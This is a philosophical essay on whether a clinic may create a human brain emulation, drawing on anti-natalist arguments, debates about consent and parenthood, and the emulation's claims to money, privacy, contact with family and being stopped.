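Benatar's argument implies that the clinic should leave the file alone. Not running it avoids the pain the emulation would feel, and Benatar thinks running it has no advantage in pleasure, because nobody would miss the pleasure if the emulation never existed.

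Benatar holds that starting a life harms the person who lives it if the life contains any pain, however much pleasure it also contains. He accepts that a life of bliss with a single pinprick would be worse than no life. On the usual view, a life is worth starting, for the person who lives it, if it contains more pleasure than pain.

That is hard to believe, but Benatar thinks the asymmetry explains several common beliefs. Most people think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Having a child for that child's own sake seems odd, while refraining for its sake seems sensible. A parent may regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but nobody can regret for a child's sake that the child never existed. And people pity those who suffer in distant countries but do not grieve that an empty island has no happy inhabitants.

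The usual objection is that the third and fourth claims apply different standards. If the absence of pain is good even when there is nobody for whom it is good, then the absence of pleasure should be bad in the same case. In *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism*, Magnusson (2022) notes that critics have called the asymmetry unmotivated and incoherent, and have accused Benatar of switching between what is good for a person and what is good impersonally. Benatar answers that he is making a claim about value, not logic. He says that one could call absent pleasures bad, but that doing so would leave the familiar beliefs unexplained.

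A simpler explanation might be that people generally have a stronger duty not to harm others than to benefit them. That would explain why the clinic must not create a miserable emulation and need not create a happy one, and it would leave the clinic free to create a happy one.

Christopher Belshaw tries to reach an anti-natalist conclusion from common-sense beliefs of this kind. McMahan (2024) explains in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* that Belshaw holds there is a reason not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but no reason to create people just because their lives would be worth living. Belshaw then argues that whatever makes these claims true also makes it wrong to create people with worthwhile lives. The two claims alone do not imply this. Even if the emulation's future happiness gives the clinic no reason to start it, Mara's wish to have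 it started may be one.

### Minds that might not be harmed

Benatar's argument does not rule out creating a mind that never suffers, because if b is zero, existence has no disadvantage in either row of the table. Gould (2021), in *Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism*, uses minds relevantly different from human ones to challenge the view that people should stop having children. Some futurists think that humanity should eventually hand over to artificial successors and go extinct gracefully. Gould suggests that, if so, people might be obliged to keep the species going until those successors emerge, and argues that anti-natalists should revise some well-known statements of their position.

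*Future minds are not a challenge to anti-natalism* (2023), a reply in the same journal, *Bioethics*, argues that Gould has misunderstood the asymmetry. It reads Gould as claiming that the good of future minds that existence does not harm could outweigh the harms of human lives now. But Benatar's argument involves no such weighing. It holds that creating a person who will experience any harm at all is unjustified, even if she might help to build a happier kind of mind. The reply allows that the asymmetry might be unsound for other reasons.

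The reply is right about what the asymmetry implies for people deciding whether to have children now, but it does not show that creating a mind incapable of suffering would be wrong. So an anti-natalist who relies on Benatar can condemn the parents and still accept the successor, which fits Chomanski's view that anti-natalists can permit some artificial minds.

Mara's emulation is unlikely to be such a mind because it has a human brain's capacities for pain, fear and grief. *Uploading Brain into Computer* says that even if engineers ought to leave emotions out of robots, it is hard to imagine an emulated human brain without them. The engineers could spare the emulation some pain by giving it a simulated body that never gets hurt, but it would still be disappointed to learn that Mara is at home with her husband and that it cannot join them. On Benatar's view, even a moment's disappointment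 makes starting the emulation a harm.

Engineers might try to replace pain with a harmless signal that still makes the emulation withdraw from danger and protect injuries. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* raises doubts about whether pain's role in regulating behaviour could be filled without suffering. Even if it could, the edited emulation would be less like Mara, so the engineers could rely less on her memories and character to predict what it would be like.

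A very short run might contain no pain. Suppose the technicians scan Mara while she is happily daydreaming, run the file for ten pleasant seconds and delete it. Unless the deletion counts as a harm, Benatar's asymmetry gives no reason against this, yet it implies that running the same file for eighty happy years with one headache would be wrong. Because it ranks the ten seconds above the eighty years, it gives the clinic little guidance on treating emulations well.

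### Arguments from risk

Anti-natalists can argue that people who procreate gamble with somebody else's life, without claiming that every life is bad or that a pinprick can outweigh a lifetime of pleasure. Benatar briefly makes this argument, comparing procreation to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. Magnusson develops it by asking when it is wrong to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. The answer normally depends on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and what reason there is for taking the risk. He considers three principles about catastrophic harm, which is harm bad enough to raise doubts about whether the victim's life is worthwhile.

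The first principle forbids imposing such a risk when the harm is very likely, as in Russian roulette. Magnusson thinks most parents pass this test because they can estimate how their child's life will go from what they know of their society and their ability to provide, and the chance of catastrophe is usually low. Benatar points out that up to half of men and a third of women will get cancer. Magnusson replies that a patient could reasonably refuse a drug that would very probably cure his cancer but would erase every memory of his family and friends, which suggests that a life with cancer in it may still be worthwhile.

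Under the second principle, even a tiny chance of catastrophe is too much. The philosopher Matti Häyry defends something like this. He gives a couple's choice not to have a child a value of zero, because nobody gains or loses. Having a child may have a positive or negative result, and he thinks it rational to avoid the possible negative. This is maximin reasoning, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. John Rawls used it for people who must choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will occupy or how likely each position is. Magnusson replies that parents do have some idea of the odds, so they need not reason this way. He adds that a ban on all risks of catastrophe would also rule out driving and invasive medicine.

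This reply works less well for the first emulations. Nobody has seen a human emulation's life go well or badly, so a clinic cannot estimate the odds as parents can. Its position is closer to that of Rawls's choosers, and if it reasoned by maximin, it would not run the file. This difference between emulations and children, unlike the earlier ones, does not depend on the maker's motives, but it would shrink as clinics learned how emulations fared.

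Magnusson thinks a third principle gives anti-natalists their best chance. It forbids imposing any risk of catastrophic harm on someone without their consent, however small, unless doing so is necessary to advance that person's essential interests. These are the interests that must be met for a minimally decent life, such as staying alive, being reasonably healthy and being free from extreme pain. For example, it seems wrong to press a button for no good reason if it has even a one-in-ten-billion chance of giving a stranger a severe electric shock.

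Creating someone is never necessary to advance that person's essential interests, because a person who never exists has no interests to neglect. The principle therefore rules out both having children and starting emulations that would be new people. But if the emulation of the dying Mara would be Mara herself, her interest in staying alive is at stake, and the clinic may proceed.

Magnusson himself doubts the principle, for two reasons. First, the essential interests of other people can sometimes justify a risk, since someone may throw a live grenade out of his living room to save his family even though it could kill a person in the street. Second, perhaps parents may sometimes impose serious risks on a child for a great but inessential benefit, as when they put a gifted daughter through years of demanding musical training that could leave her miserable and isolated.

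The first exception might favour either children or emulations. Magnusson mentions Samuel Scheffler's conjecture that people's projects lose much of their value unless others will live on after them. This could justify creating enough children to carry those projects on. But if emulations could do so just as well, and with less risk of suffering, the same reasoning would favour emulations. Mara's wish for someone to finish her book is a much weaker reason, because finishing it is not an essential interest, as her family's survival is.

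### Twenty-five per cent

In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Vance imagines a world where everybody dies at 40. Barry, an amateur gene editor, has made a contagious virus that would give people another 80 years on average but would do something horrific to a quarter of them, such as causing a debilitating disease or making them suicidal or murderous. Barry cannot reproduce the virus and has no time to ask anyone, so he releases it. Vance thinks this is wrong even if nearly everybody gains overall, and he thinks parents do something similar.

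To show this, Vance lists the chances that a child in the United States will suffer or commit various terrible things, including an 8.5 per cent chance of disabling chronic pain and a 12 per cent chance of being raped. The chances add up to 81.2 per cent, but because one person can appear in several categories, he lowers the total to 25 per cent to be cautious. Even if the categories overlapped completely, the total would be 29 per cent, the size of the largest category, severe violence by a partner. But that category ranges from knife attacks to being hurt by hair-pulling, so it is open to dispute how many of these lives are as damaged as the argument requires.

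Vance borrows Benatar's distinction between a life worth living and a life worth initiating, which has to meet a higher standard, so he is not saying that a quarter of lives are not worth living. On this view, a person who develops multiple sclerosis may have good reason to go on living, but a parent should not knowingly start a life that will include the disease. Vance also thinks parents share responsibility for what their children do to others. By his estimate, 15 to 20 per cent of American children will grow up to commit murder, rape or serious physical or sexual abuse.

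An emulation would face very different risks. It could not develop a muscle-wasting disease and may never age. If its donor is fifty and has never hurt anybody, the clinic knows far more about its likely conduct than parents know about a baby's. An emulation with a 5 per cent chance of severe distress would therefore seem less risky than a child, for whom Vance's figure is 25 per cent. Somebody who accepts his figures and still has children cannot easily object to that emulation on the size of the risk alone.

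Emulation could cause much greater harm than ordinary procreation. If a fault causes agony in an emulation that runs at a thousand times the speed of a brain, and nobody notices for a week, the emulation suffers for about nineteen years. Someone could also get hold of the emulation and copy it ten thousand times. Parents cannot accidentally expose a child to either danger. If these dangers are real, a person can consistently accept the risks of ordinary procreation and reject those of emulation. If a clinic could reliably limit the speed, monitor the emulation and prevent copying, that person would have to reconsider the objection to emulation.

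Vance similarly thinks having children could become permissible if people did enough to cure disease, reduce violence and relieve pain. So his argument does not rule out emulations in principle. It could even permit a well-protected emulation before it permits a human birth.

Vance adds a principle of moral caution. If it is unclear whether an act is permissible but clear that refraining is, one should refrain. A junkyard worker who is 25 per cent sure that a child has climbed into a car should not crush the car. Since nobody doubts that people may remain childless, Vance concludes that they should. The principle seems too strong, because it would forbid almost any ordinary pleasure about which there was a reasonable doubt. Under this principle, the clinic should refuse the healthy Mara, since refusing her is clearly permissible. But the principle does not settle the case of the dying Mara.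 If the emulation would be her, refusing to run the file means letting her die, so refusing is not clearly permissible either.

### Approval without delusion

Lang tries to break the parity in a different way, by defending "anti-AI-natalism" without accepting anti-natalism about humans. Anti-AI-natalism is the view that creating sentient AI is impermissible because of the risks to the AI itself. Lang argues that Shiffrin's objection to imposing harms for the sake of pure benefits fails against parents, because they can ordinarily expect that their child will later endorse having been created, and without being deluded. On Lang's view, the objection succeeds against makers of sentient AI because they cannot reasonably expect this.

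The argument depends on the claim that expected approval can help justify creating somebody, which Singh denies and Pallies accepts. If Singh is right, the difference Lang describes exists but does not excuse parents. If Pallies is right, the difference matters a good deal, and the evidence about human beings mostly supports Lang. Pallies cites surveys of life satisfaction covering 1.3 million people in 51 countries, with largely favourable results. He also reports that more than 15 per cent of American adolescents and about 4 per cent of adults had seriously considered suicide within the previous year. Those figures are compatible with expecting most children to be glad they exist, but not with taking it for granted.

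Pallies compares a parent's confidence to that of someone planning a difficult hike. Hikers can be justified in expecting to finish if they have prepared properly, conditions are good, they are committed, and most people in a similar position have succeeded. A clinic making the first human emulation can meet the first three criteria but not the fourth, because nobody has attempted it before.

The word "undeluded" raises a difficulty for parents too. In Metzinger's *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, a superintelligence decides that non-existence is in the best interests of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It thinks people fail to see this because evolution has given them an "existence bias". If human approval of life is a delusion of this kind, parents cannot expect undeluded approval either, and Lang's distinction fails. Pallies replies that bias matters less to approval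 than to belief. A father may be wrong to believe that his daughter's gymnastics routine was the best in the competition, but there is nothing wrong with his being gladdest about hers. Similarly, people may be glad of their own lives without having misjudged anything.

A scan would copy the existence bias along with the rest of Mara's brain. So if the bias makes a child's approval less authoritative, it does the same to the emulation's. An AI designed from scratch might lack the bias, or might have it because its engineers put it there.

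### The emulation of a contented adult

Mara's emulation falls somewhere between a child and the AI Lang has in mind. Suppose Mara is fifty, likes her life and has always been glad to exist. The clinic knows what she values, but not what living in a computer will be like for someone with those values.

| New being | Does its maker know its values? | Does its maker know what its life will be like? |
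|---|---|---|
| Child | Hardly at all | Roughly, from billions of other lives |
| Sentient AI designed from scratch | Perhaps, if the maker chose them | No |
| Emulation of a contented adult | Very largely | No |

Knowing the emulation's values does not make up for ignorance of its circumstances. Someone may know exactly what her sister likes to eat and still be unable to say whether she will like a fruit that nobody has tasted. Let t be the chance that life in the computer turns out to be tolerable for someone like Mara, and c the chance that she would then endorse having been created. If she would never endorse an intolerable life, the chance of endorsement is

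P = t × c.

Suppose, with invented figures, that c is 0.95 because Mara is so contented, and that t could be anything from 0.3 to 0.95. Then P is between about 0.29 and 0.90. The clinic could raise c a little by interviewing Mara for weeks, but that would hardly narrow the range of P, because most of the uncertainty is about t.

Her contentment may also be misleading. If Mara is happy because of her husband, her garden and her morning swim, her emulation will want the things it has lost. A donor would be a better choice if she is content mainly by temperament and has stayed cheerful through a divorce, a move abroad and a long illness. So might a donor who is housebound and in pain but loves reading and talking to friends, because a computer could give her emulation most of what she values and spare it the pain. The happiest or most enthusiastic donor may not be the one whose emulation is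 most likely to be glad it exists.

The clinic could learn something about t before it ran an emulation. Mara might spend a month in the planned environment with a headset, with the same work and company her emulation would have. If she hated it, that would be a strong reason to stop. If she enjoyed it, the evidence would be weaker, because she could take the headset off and go home at any time.

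Better evidence would have to come from emulations. If several hundred had lived for years, knew what they were, could speak freely and were nearly all glad to exist, a clinic could expect the next contented donor's emulation to be glad too, about as reasonably as parents expect this of a child. Lang's argument would then no longer distinguish emulation from having children. It still does for the first few emulations, and whoever starts them will need a justification other than expecting them to approve.

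## What the donor's consent can and cannot settle for the emulation

Suppose Mara's emulation has been running for a week. It asks the clinic for money, privacy and a call to its family, and on a bad night it asks to be stopped. The clinic still has Mara's consent form and wonders whether the form affects its answers. On the new-person view, the comparison with having children might seem to make the form worthless here:

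1. When parents agree to conceive a child, their agreement waives none of the child's claims.
2. Emulating oneself is like conceiving a child.
3. So the donor's consent waives none of the emulation's claims.
4. So the donor's consent is irrelevant to the emulation's interests.

Parents plainly cannot bind a child by what they agree to before conception. If a couple planning a baby agree that the child will sleep in the shed and work on their farm without pay, the child can ignore the agreement, however sincere it was. Parents can sometimes give up a claim for a child who already exists, for example by settling a lawsuit over an injury, but their authority to do so comes from being guardians, who must act for the child's good, and not from having agreed to conceive.

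The second step depends on the new-person view. If the emulation is Mara, she may have signed the consent herself and waived any complaint about waking up in a computer, but she would keep most of her other claims. Kant held that a contract to give up all one's freedom is void, because the person who made it would stop being a person and so could not have a duty to keep it. People who find that reasoning too quick can still agree that nobody can sign away the right to quit.

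On the new-person view, the third step holds even if emulation is not much like conception. It rests on the general rule that people may waive only their own claims unless someone has authorised them to do more.

The mistake is in the fourth step. Consent that waives nothing may still affect what the emulation needs and who has to provide it. If a father tells a hospital that his daughter is allergic to penicillin, he waives none of her claims, but a doctor who ignored him would be reckless.

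Mara can also use the form to give the emulation claims against the clinic that it would otherwise lack. People can benefit others without asking them, as a grandmother does when she sets up a trust for her unborn grandchildren. Mara could make the clinic promise to set aside money, admit an outside inspector and never sell the file, and the emulation could then hold the clinic to those promises. If the form also committed the emulation to a year of unpaid bookkeeping, the emulation could ignore that clause and still rely on the others.

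### What Mara's signature does

Mara's consent permits the scan, which would otherwise wrong her. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that governments might ban attempts to simulate living people without their consent. Such a ban would mainly protect people in Mara's position. An emulation made from a stolen scan would have the same interests as one made from a willing donor's scan, though it would probably be more distressed at first because it would not remember agreeing to the scan.

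Consent to making something also leaves much of its later treatment undecided. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), which concerns AI re-creations of the dead, describes how Michael Bommer authorised a company called Eternos to make a digital representation of him. Its operation after his death depended on his spouse, the provider and AI models that could change. The paper concludes that consent "begins authority; it does not finish it". The unsettled questions in that case concern Bommer's wishes and the people he left behind. For a conscious emulation, they would also concern the emulation's own wishes.

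The signature is also evidence of what the emulation would have wanted before anyone could ask it. If the emulation is too confused to speak once it is running, what Mara told the clinic about what frightens and calms her may still help the staff. But once the emulation can answer questions, the staff should ask it rather than rely on what Mara said.

Finally, the signature helps to show who took on responsibility for the emulation. If thieves scanned Mara in her sleep and started an emulation, she might pity it and want to help, but she would not have taken on a parent's duties. When she signs a form asking the clinic to create somebody, she is one of the people who chose to do it, so her consent adds to what she owes the emulation. A clinic that responds to the emulation's complaint by showing it the form is giving it evidence that the clinic and Mara created it on purpose.

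### A debt that nobody can call in

The clinic might argue that the emulation owes its existence to the form and must accept the terms. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot that can think and feel as a human can, and that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its owner would rather spend the $10 on a magazine. When the robot protests, the owner says it should be grateful for the time it has had.

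People sometimes defend eating humanely raised meat with a similar argument. They say the steer has had a happy life and would never have lived if the rancher had not planned to slaughter it. Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure how well this works for cattle, but they reject it for the robot. They compare the owner to Ana and Vijay, who have a son and give him eight happy years. When he turns nine, the couple decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him, and since nobody else will take him, they kill him painlessly. Ana and Vijay say they would never have had him if they had known they would have to pay until he was eighteen.

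The couple's excuse fails even if all of it is true. Once the boy exists, killing him deprives him of the rest of his life, so it makes him worse off in the ordinary way. The same goes for Mara's emulation. If the form provides for one year of running time, and the clinic would have refused to start the software on any other terms, that explains why the emulation exists but does not justify deleting it when the year is up.

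In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) states that a potential being joins the moral community once it becomes actual, and its interests then count. He adds that how it came into existence does not affect its moral status. He revised these principles in 2005, and *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* published them in 2007.

Consent from more donors would not settle how a clinic may treat an emulation. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a case in which a company, OpenMind, scans thousands of volunteers to build Emma, then induces fear in her until she stops thinking unwelcome thoughts. They judge that this treatment would be grossly wrong if anyone did it to a human being. The volunteers could consent to being scanned, but not to what the company did to Emma.

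### What the comparison with parenthood adds

Strangers, as well as the donor, have to respect the emulation's claims against torture, deception and forced labour. If the donor is like a parent, the donor also has a greater duty to help the emulation than strangers do.

Kant derives parents' duties to their child from the child's lack of consent to being born. In the part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) on parents and children, he argues that a child is a free being, and that nobody can conceive of a free being as the product of a merely physical process. For practical purposes, we should therefore regard procreation as an act by which "a person is brought without his consent into the world" through other people's free choice. Those people are therefore obliged to make the child content with its condition as far as they can, and they may not destroy it as if it were their property or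 abandon it to chance.

Anti-natalists start from the same fact, that nobody asked the child, and conclude that people should not have children, whereas Kant concludes that parents must look after the children they have. His duty to make children content is demanding, since few parents could promise that, but it is more reasonable because he limits it to what is in their power. According to Kant, children have a right to their parents' care from birth, without any contract or other legal act. So the clinic can't deny the emulation support on the grounds that the consent form never mentioned it.

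Kant adds that parents who raise a child may hope for gratitude but have no enforceable claim to repayment. By the same reasoning, the clinic may not bill the emulation for the scan or make it work until it has paid for its creation.

According to Kant, parents' authority over a child and their duty to support it both end when the child can support itself. Nobody would ever have a parent's right to command an emulation, but it could be owed support for years, because it may be unable to support itself if other people own the computer it runs on and keep its earnings.

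Bostrom states the duty more briefly, as a principle that procreators must "make fair provisions for their progeny". He does not define "fair", but at a minimum the provisions should include whatever the emulation needs to go on living without having to ask the clinic for electricity each month.

Shiffrin's weaker conclusion, that Wealthy is responsible for the arm his gold cube broke, supports a duty to repair harm. Suppose a fault in the scan gives the emulation headaches that would cost $20,000 to cure. The clinic has to pay for the cure, however good the rest of the emulation's life is. Some harms can't be cured. For example, the emulation may always miss Mara's husband. Shiffrin expects parents to share and relieve burdens as well as pay for them, so the clinic should at least help the emulation find other company.

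In *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?*, Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) argue that part of a parent's duty applies before the child exists. Under their principle of parental responsibility, people should try not to have children unless they can give them a decent chance of a good life. They argue that no loving parent could justify having a child by saying that its life will be miserable but not so awful that it longs for death. A clinic could violate the same principle by starting an emulation it cannot afford to keep running.

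The clinic has duties to the emulation because it has put the emulation in need. People acquire duties in this way even to those they feel nothing for, such as a stranger they have knocked off a bicycle. Sceptics may still doubt that makers have special duties. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015), a response to Schwitzgebel's work, argues that parents treat their children specially out of a deep impulse, which existed long before philosophers offered principles for it. That may well be how parental care began, but the clinic's duties don't depend on such an impulse. If its staff don't feel one, the emulation has more reason to want their duties written down.

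### Donor, laboratory or operator

Mara supplied the memories and character, a laboratory built the emulation from them, and an operator started it and now runs the computer. Any of them might say that one of the others is the parent.

Reproductive medicine divides biological parenthood similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a child can have genetic parents, who supply the egg and sperm, and a third parent who carries the pregnancy. Mara is a little like a genetic parent, and the laboratory is a little like the woman who carries the child. The operator resembles a guardian who takes the child home but, unlike a guardian, can also pause the emulation.

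An emulation probably has more than one parent. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who buy and launch an artificial mind, or adopt one from an earlier caretaker, take on duties similar to its builder's. Besides comparing makers to parents and gods, they consider employment as a model for these duties. They think it is usually too weak, though it could fit a mind that can survive independently and willingly joins a new caretaker. Bostrom and Shulman assign duties both to an AI's original developer and to whoever causes a particular instance to exist. If the operator runs ten copies of Mara's file, it has duties to all ten and cannot leave their support to the laboratory.

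What each party controls is a good guide to its share of the responsibility. The laboratory should answer for damage from the scan, and the operator for the emulation's surroundings, speed and security. Mara controls none of these, but she asked for the emulation and can tell the others what it is likely to need. Bostrom also thinks that procreators share responsibility for what their progeny do, to the extent that they control what sort of being they create. Mara chose to have someone with her temper created, so she may have some responsibility if the emulation loses its temper, although the emulation is an adult and Bostrom would hold it fully responsible too.

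These shares matter mostly among the makers. The emulation should be able to ask any of them for urgent help and leave them to divide the bill afterwards. Otherwise it could spend its first month without a reliable computer while their lawyers argued about who was responsible for it as a parent. If Mara was dying and the scan destroyed her brain, her share could come out of her estate.

### In somebody else's power

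All these duties are of little use if the people who have them can ignore them safely. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks whether it is permissible to create an emulation, or "sim", that will be at other people's mercy. He uses a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. B is vulnerable to A if, and only if:

- B lacks something that B needs in order to flourish,
- B can get it only from A, and
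- A is free to withhold it.

Chomanski treats this as the extreme case and allows for degrees. B is less vulnerable if there are several independent suppliers, if the thing supplied is less important, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. An emulation on a private computer is close to the extreme case, because it needs electricity and processing time that only the operator can provide, and the operator can turn it off. Anyone with access to the system can also erase, alter or secretly copy the emulation.

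Small children are about as vulnerable as an emulation, and philosophers disagree about whether that is bad for them. Chomanski thinks it would be bad for an adult to stay that vulnerable indefinitely. Adults become vulnerable to friends, lovers and airline pilots, but they seldom need friends or lovers to stay alive, and they choose to board the plane. An emulation has made no such choice. On the new-person view, Mara's consent can't replace that choice, because she is a different person and isn't the one made vulnerable.

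Chomanski does not conclude that creating emulations is always wrong. He tests the question with a story about Balthasar, who lives in a world with many frozen embryos that will probably never develop. A genie offers to turn one of them into a child with a good chance of a decent life. But the genie will also implant an indestructible device that only Balthasar will control, which can change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill the child instantly.

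In the first version, everyone always does what justice requires and never puts their own welfare above doing right. Chomanski thinks that the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept, because nobody will abuse the device. In the second version, people are thoroughly selfish and often enjoy hurting each other. Accepting would be plainly wrong, and supervision would not help, because the supervisors would be just as cruel. The real world lies between the two. Chomanski concludes that whether people may impose such vulnerability depends largely on what they and others can be expected to do with the power it gives them.

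In the first version, a child who grew up and learned about the device would have good reason to want control of it, even if Balthasar had never used it. A perfectly just Balthasar would presumably hand it over. If so, the ideal case supports creating a vulnerable being only if its maker will give up the power once that being can use it, which Mara's emulation could do from the start.

Chomanski then looks for institutions that would work among imperfect people. He thinks a complete ban would lose the benefits of emulation and could create a black market, while leaving makers unregulated would let some of them abuse their power. But he finds problems with each of the usual ways of regulating them:

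- Licences for makers could fall under the control of interest groups, as critics of licensing parents have warned.
- An agency modelled on child protection might achieve little. Several studies found that mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing.
- Review boards like those for medical research have little solid evidence of success behind them.
- Sandberg has proposed strict privacy rules, and legal protection or ownership of the hardware for emulated people. Somebody would still have to enforce these rules, and enforcers can be selfish or ignorant too.
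- Citizens in a democracy could challenge bad policies, but most voters know little about policy and might not care enough about emulations to learn.

Chomanski is more optimistic about protecting emulations through competing institutions than through a single central one. If emulations can earn money, they can hire firms to protect them and leave any firm that does it badly. Rival firms would have a financial reason to look for neglected emulations, since each would be a potential customer. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well. He calls these proposals schematic and leaves open which protections would be best.

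Animal emulations could not hire anyone, so he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He notes that the plaintiffs would then profit from abuse, and thinks the makers' insurers might help prevent it.

Competition would give an emulation more than one possible protector, which it lacks under Vrousalis's definition. But the operator can block its access to protection firms. In its first hour, Mara's emulation has no income, no bank account and perhaps no connection to the outside world, so it can reach a firm only through the operator it needs protection from. Slow or depressed emulations may never earn enough to interest a firm. And if an emulation moves to a better host but the old host keeps a copy, that copy may be another person still in the old host's power.

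Nobody has tried competing protection firms with emulations, so the poor results of child protection agencies do not show that firms would do better. Bostrom and Shulman favour something closer to a public service. They think society needs to be able to monitor even privately owned computers that can house digital minds, and that some equivalent of child protection may be necessary. An agency with a right of entry could give every emulation a way to contact the outside world, and the emulation could then choose among competing protectors.

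Chomanski remarks in a footnote that protecting the emulation would be easier if it were the same person as the donor, because donors could then hire their protectors before the scan. Mara could do much of this even if the emulation is someone else. She could pay a firm in advance to check on it from its first minute, just as parents can buy insurance for a baby before it is born. The emulation would be free to replace the firm.

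Donors who expect to wake up in the computer have selfish reasons to protect the emulation. McKenzie and colleagues mention the worry that an emulation might run on a system controlled by somebody who does not have its interests at heart, and suggest that this might concern people more if they believe the emulation would be them. A dying donor who believes that might therefore arrange better protection than the healthy Mara, who expects to go home.

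### When the emulation asks for money

The emulation remembers earning Mara's savings and asks for half of them. On the new-person view, it did not earn them, and Mara may keep them all. It can still ask her and the clinic for fair provision, which might include a secure computer, money for running costs and time to find work. If it does the clinic's bookkeeping, it should be paid and be free to resign.

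The emulation would need some legal standing to keep any of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for letting digital people own property, make contracts and bring claims against humans who injure them. It also warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over, by giving them more legitimate power. That risk is a reason to choose rights carefully for whole populations of digital minds, but a poor reason to withhold wages from one emulated bookkeeper.

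The makers would have a duty to provide for an emulation even if it asked for nothing. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry that people will be tempted to build minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. They want such minds to be free to explore other values. A clinic could produce a similarly self-sacrificing mind without designing it that way, by emulating a donor who has always put everyone else first. Her emulation might sincerely refuse its wages, so the clinic should keep the money for it in case it changes its mind.

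### When it asks for privacy

Mara agreed that the clinic could keep an intimate record of her brain. As far as her own privacy is concerned, her consent covers her memories up to the scan, but the staff need the emulation's permission to read what it has thought since.

The clinic also has to protect the emulation from other people, which is difficult without inspections. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. The emulation might accept this more readily than a technician reading its thoughts, though it would have to trust that the inspector had forgotten.

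Mara consented to creating an emulation that would know all her secrets, so she cannot complain that it knows them, but she can still object if it sells them to a newspaper. The emulation may want to write about a childhood it remembers as its own, and the two will have to compromise, as sisters do when one of them writes a memoir. Some of the secrets also belong to friends who confided in Mara and never consented to sharing them with the emulation.

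### When it asks to see its family

The emulation wants to talk to Mara's husband and grown daughter. Neither of them agreed to a second Mara, and Mara could not agree for them. *Beloved Afterlives* cites a proposal by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska that people who re-create the dead should get consent from both the person who supplied the data and whoever will interact with the result. The same rule seems right here. The clinic should forward the emulation's letter and let the family decide whether to reply.

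Mara cannot forbid the contact, because her daughter is an adult and may write to whomever she likes. If the daughter were six, Mara and her husband could decide for her, as they would with any other adult who wanted to see her, and the emulation would have to live with their decision even though it remembers giving birth to her. Waking up to that would be terrible, and everyone could have foreseen it. Before starting the software, the clinic should have asked the family whether they would take a call from the emulation. If they all said no, the clinic would have had a strong reason not to start someone who would want almost nothing except contact with them.

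### When it asks to be stopped

The emulation does not have to go on living just because Mara's form provides for a year of operation or her book is half finished. On the new-person view it never promised anything, and even on the same-person view Mara could change her mind.

Steinbock and McClamrock explain that when people judge that an infant would be better off dead, they have to imagine a proxy who acts for it, because the infant has no view of its own. For a competent adult, this judgement usually requires that the person considers their own life not worth living. The emulation is an adult, so its own judgement should carry the same weight. The staff may still check whether a fault is distorting its judgement or whether they could repair the cause of its misery, and they should offer to pause the emulation while they check.

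If the emulation still wants to stop after a fair hearing, the clinic has to decide what to do with the saved copies. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* observes that keeping backups of a digital mind may reduce the risk of wrongfully destroying it, but only by multiplying the risk of wrongful creation. A copy saved on the last day contains someone who has just asked to stop. Restarting it would either override the emulation's decision or create another person with the same wish.

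The original scan is different, because it records Mara on Monday, when she was still enthusiastic. She may tell the clinic to delete it. If she wants to make another emulation, the staff should first tell her what the last one said before it stopped. When she first consented, she could only predict what the emulation's life would be like, and someone with her mind has since lived that life and asked for it to end.
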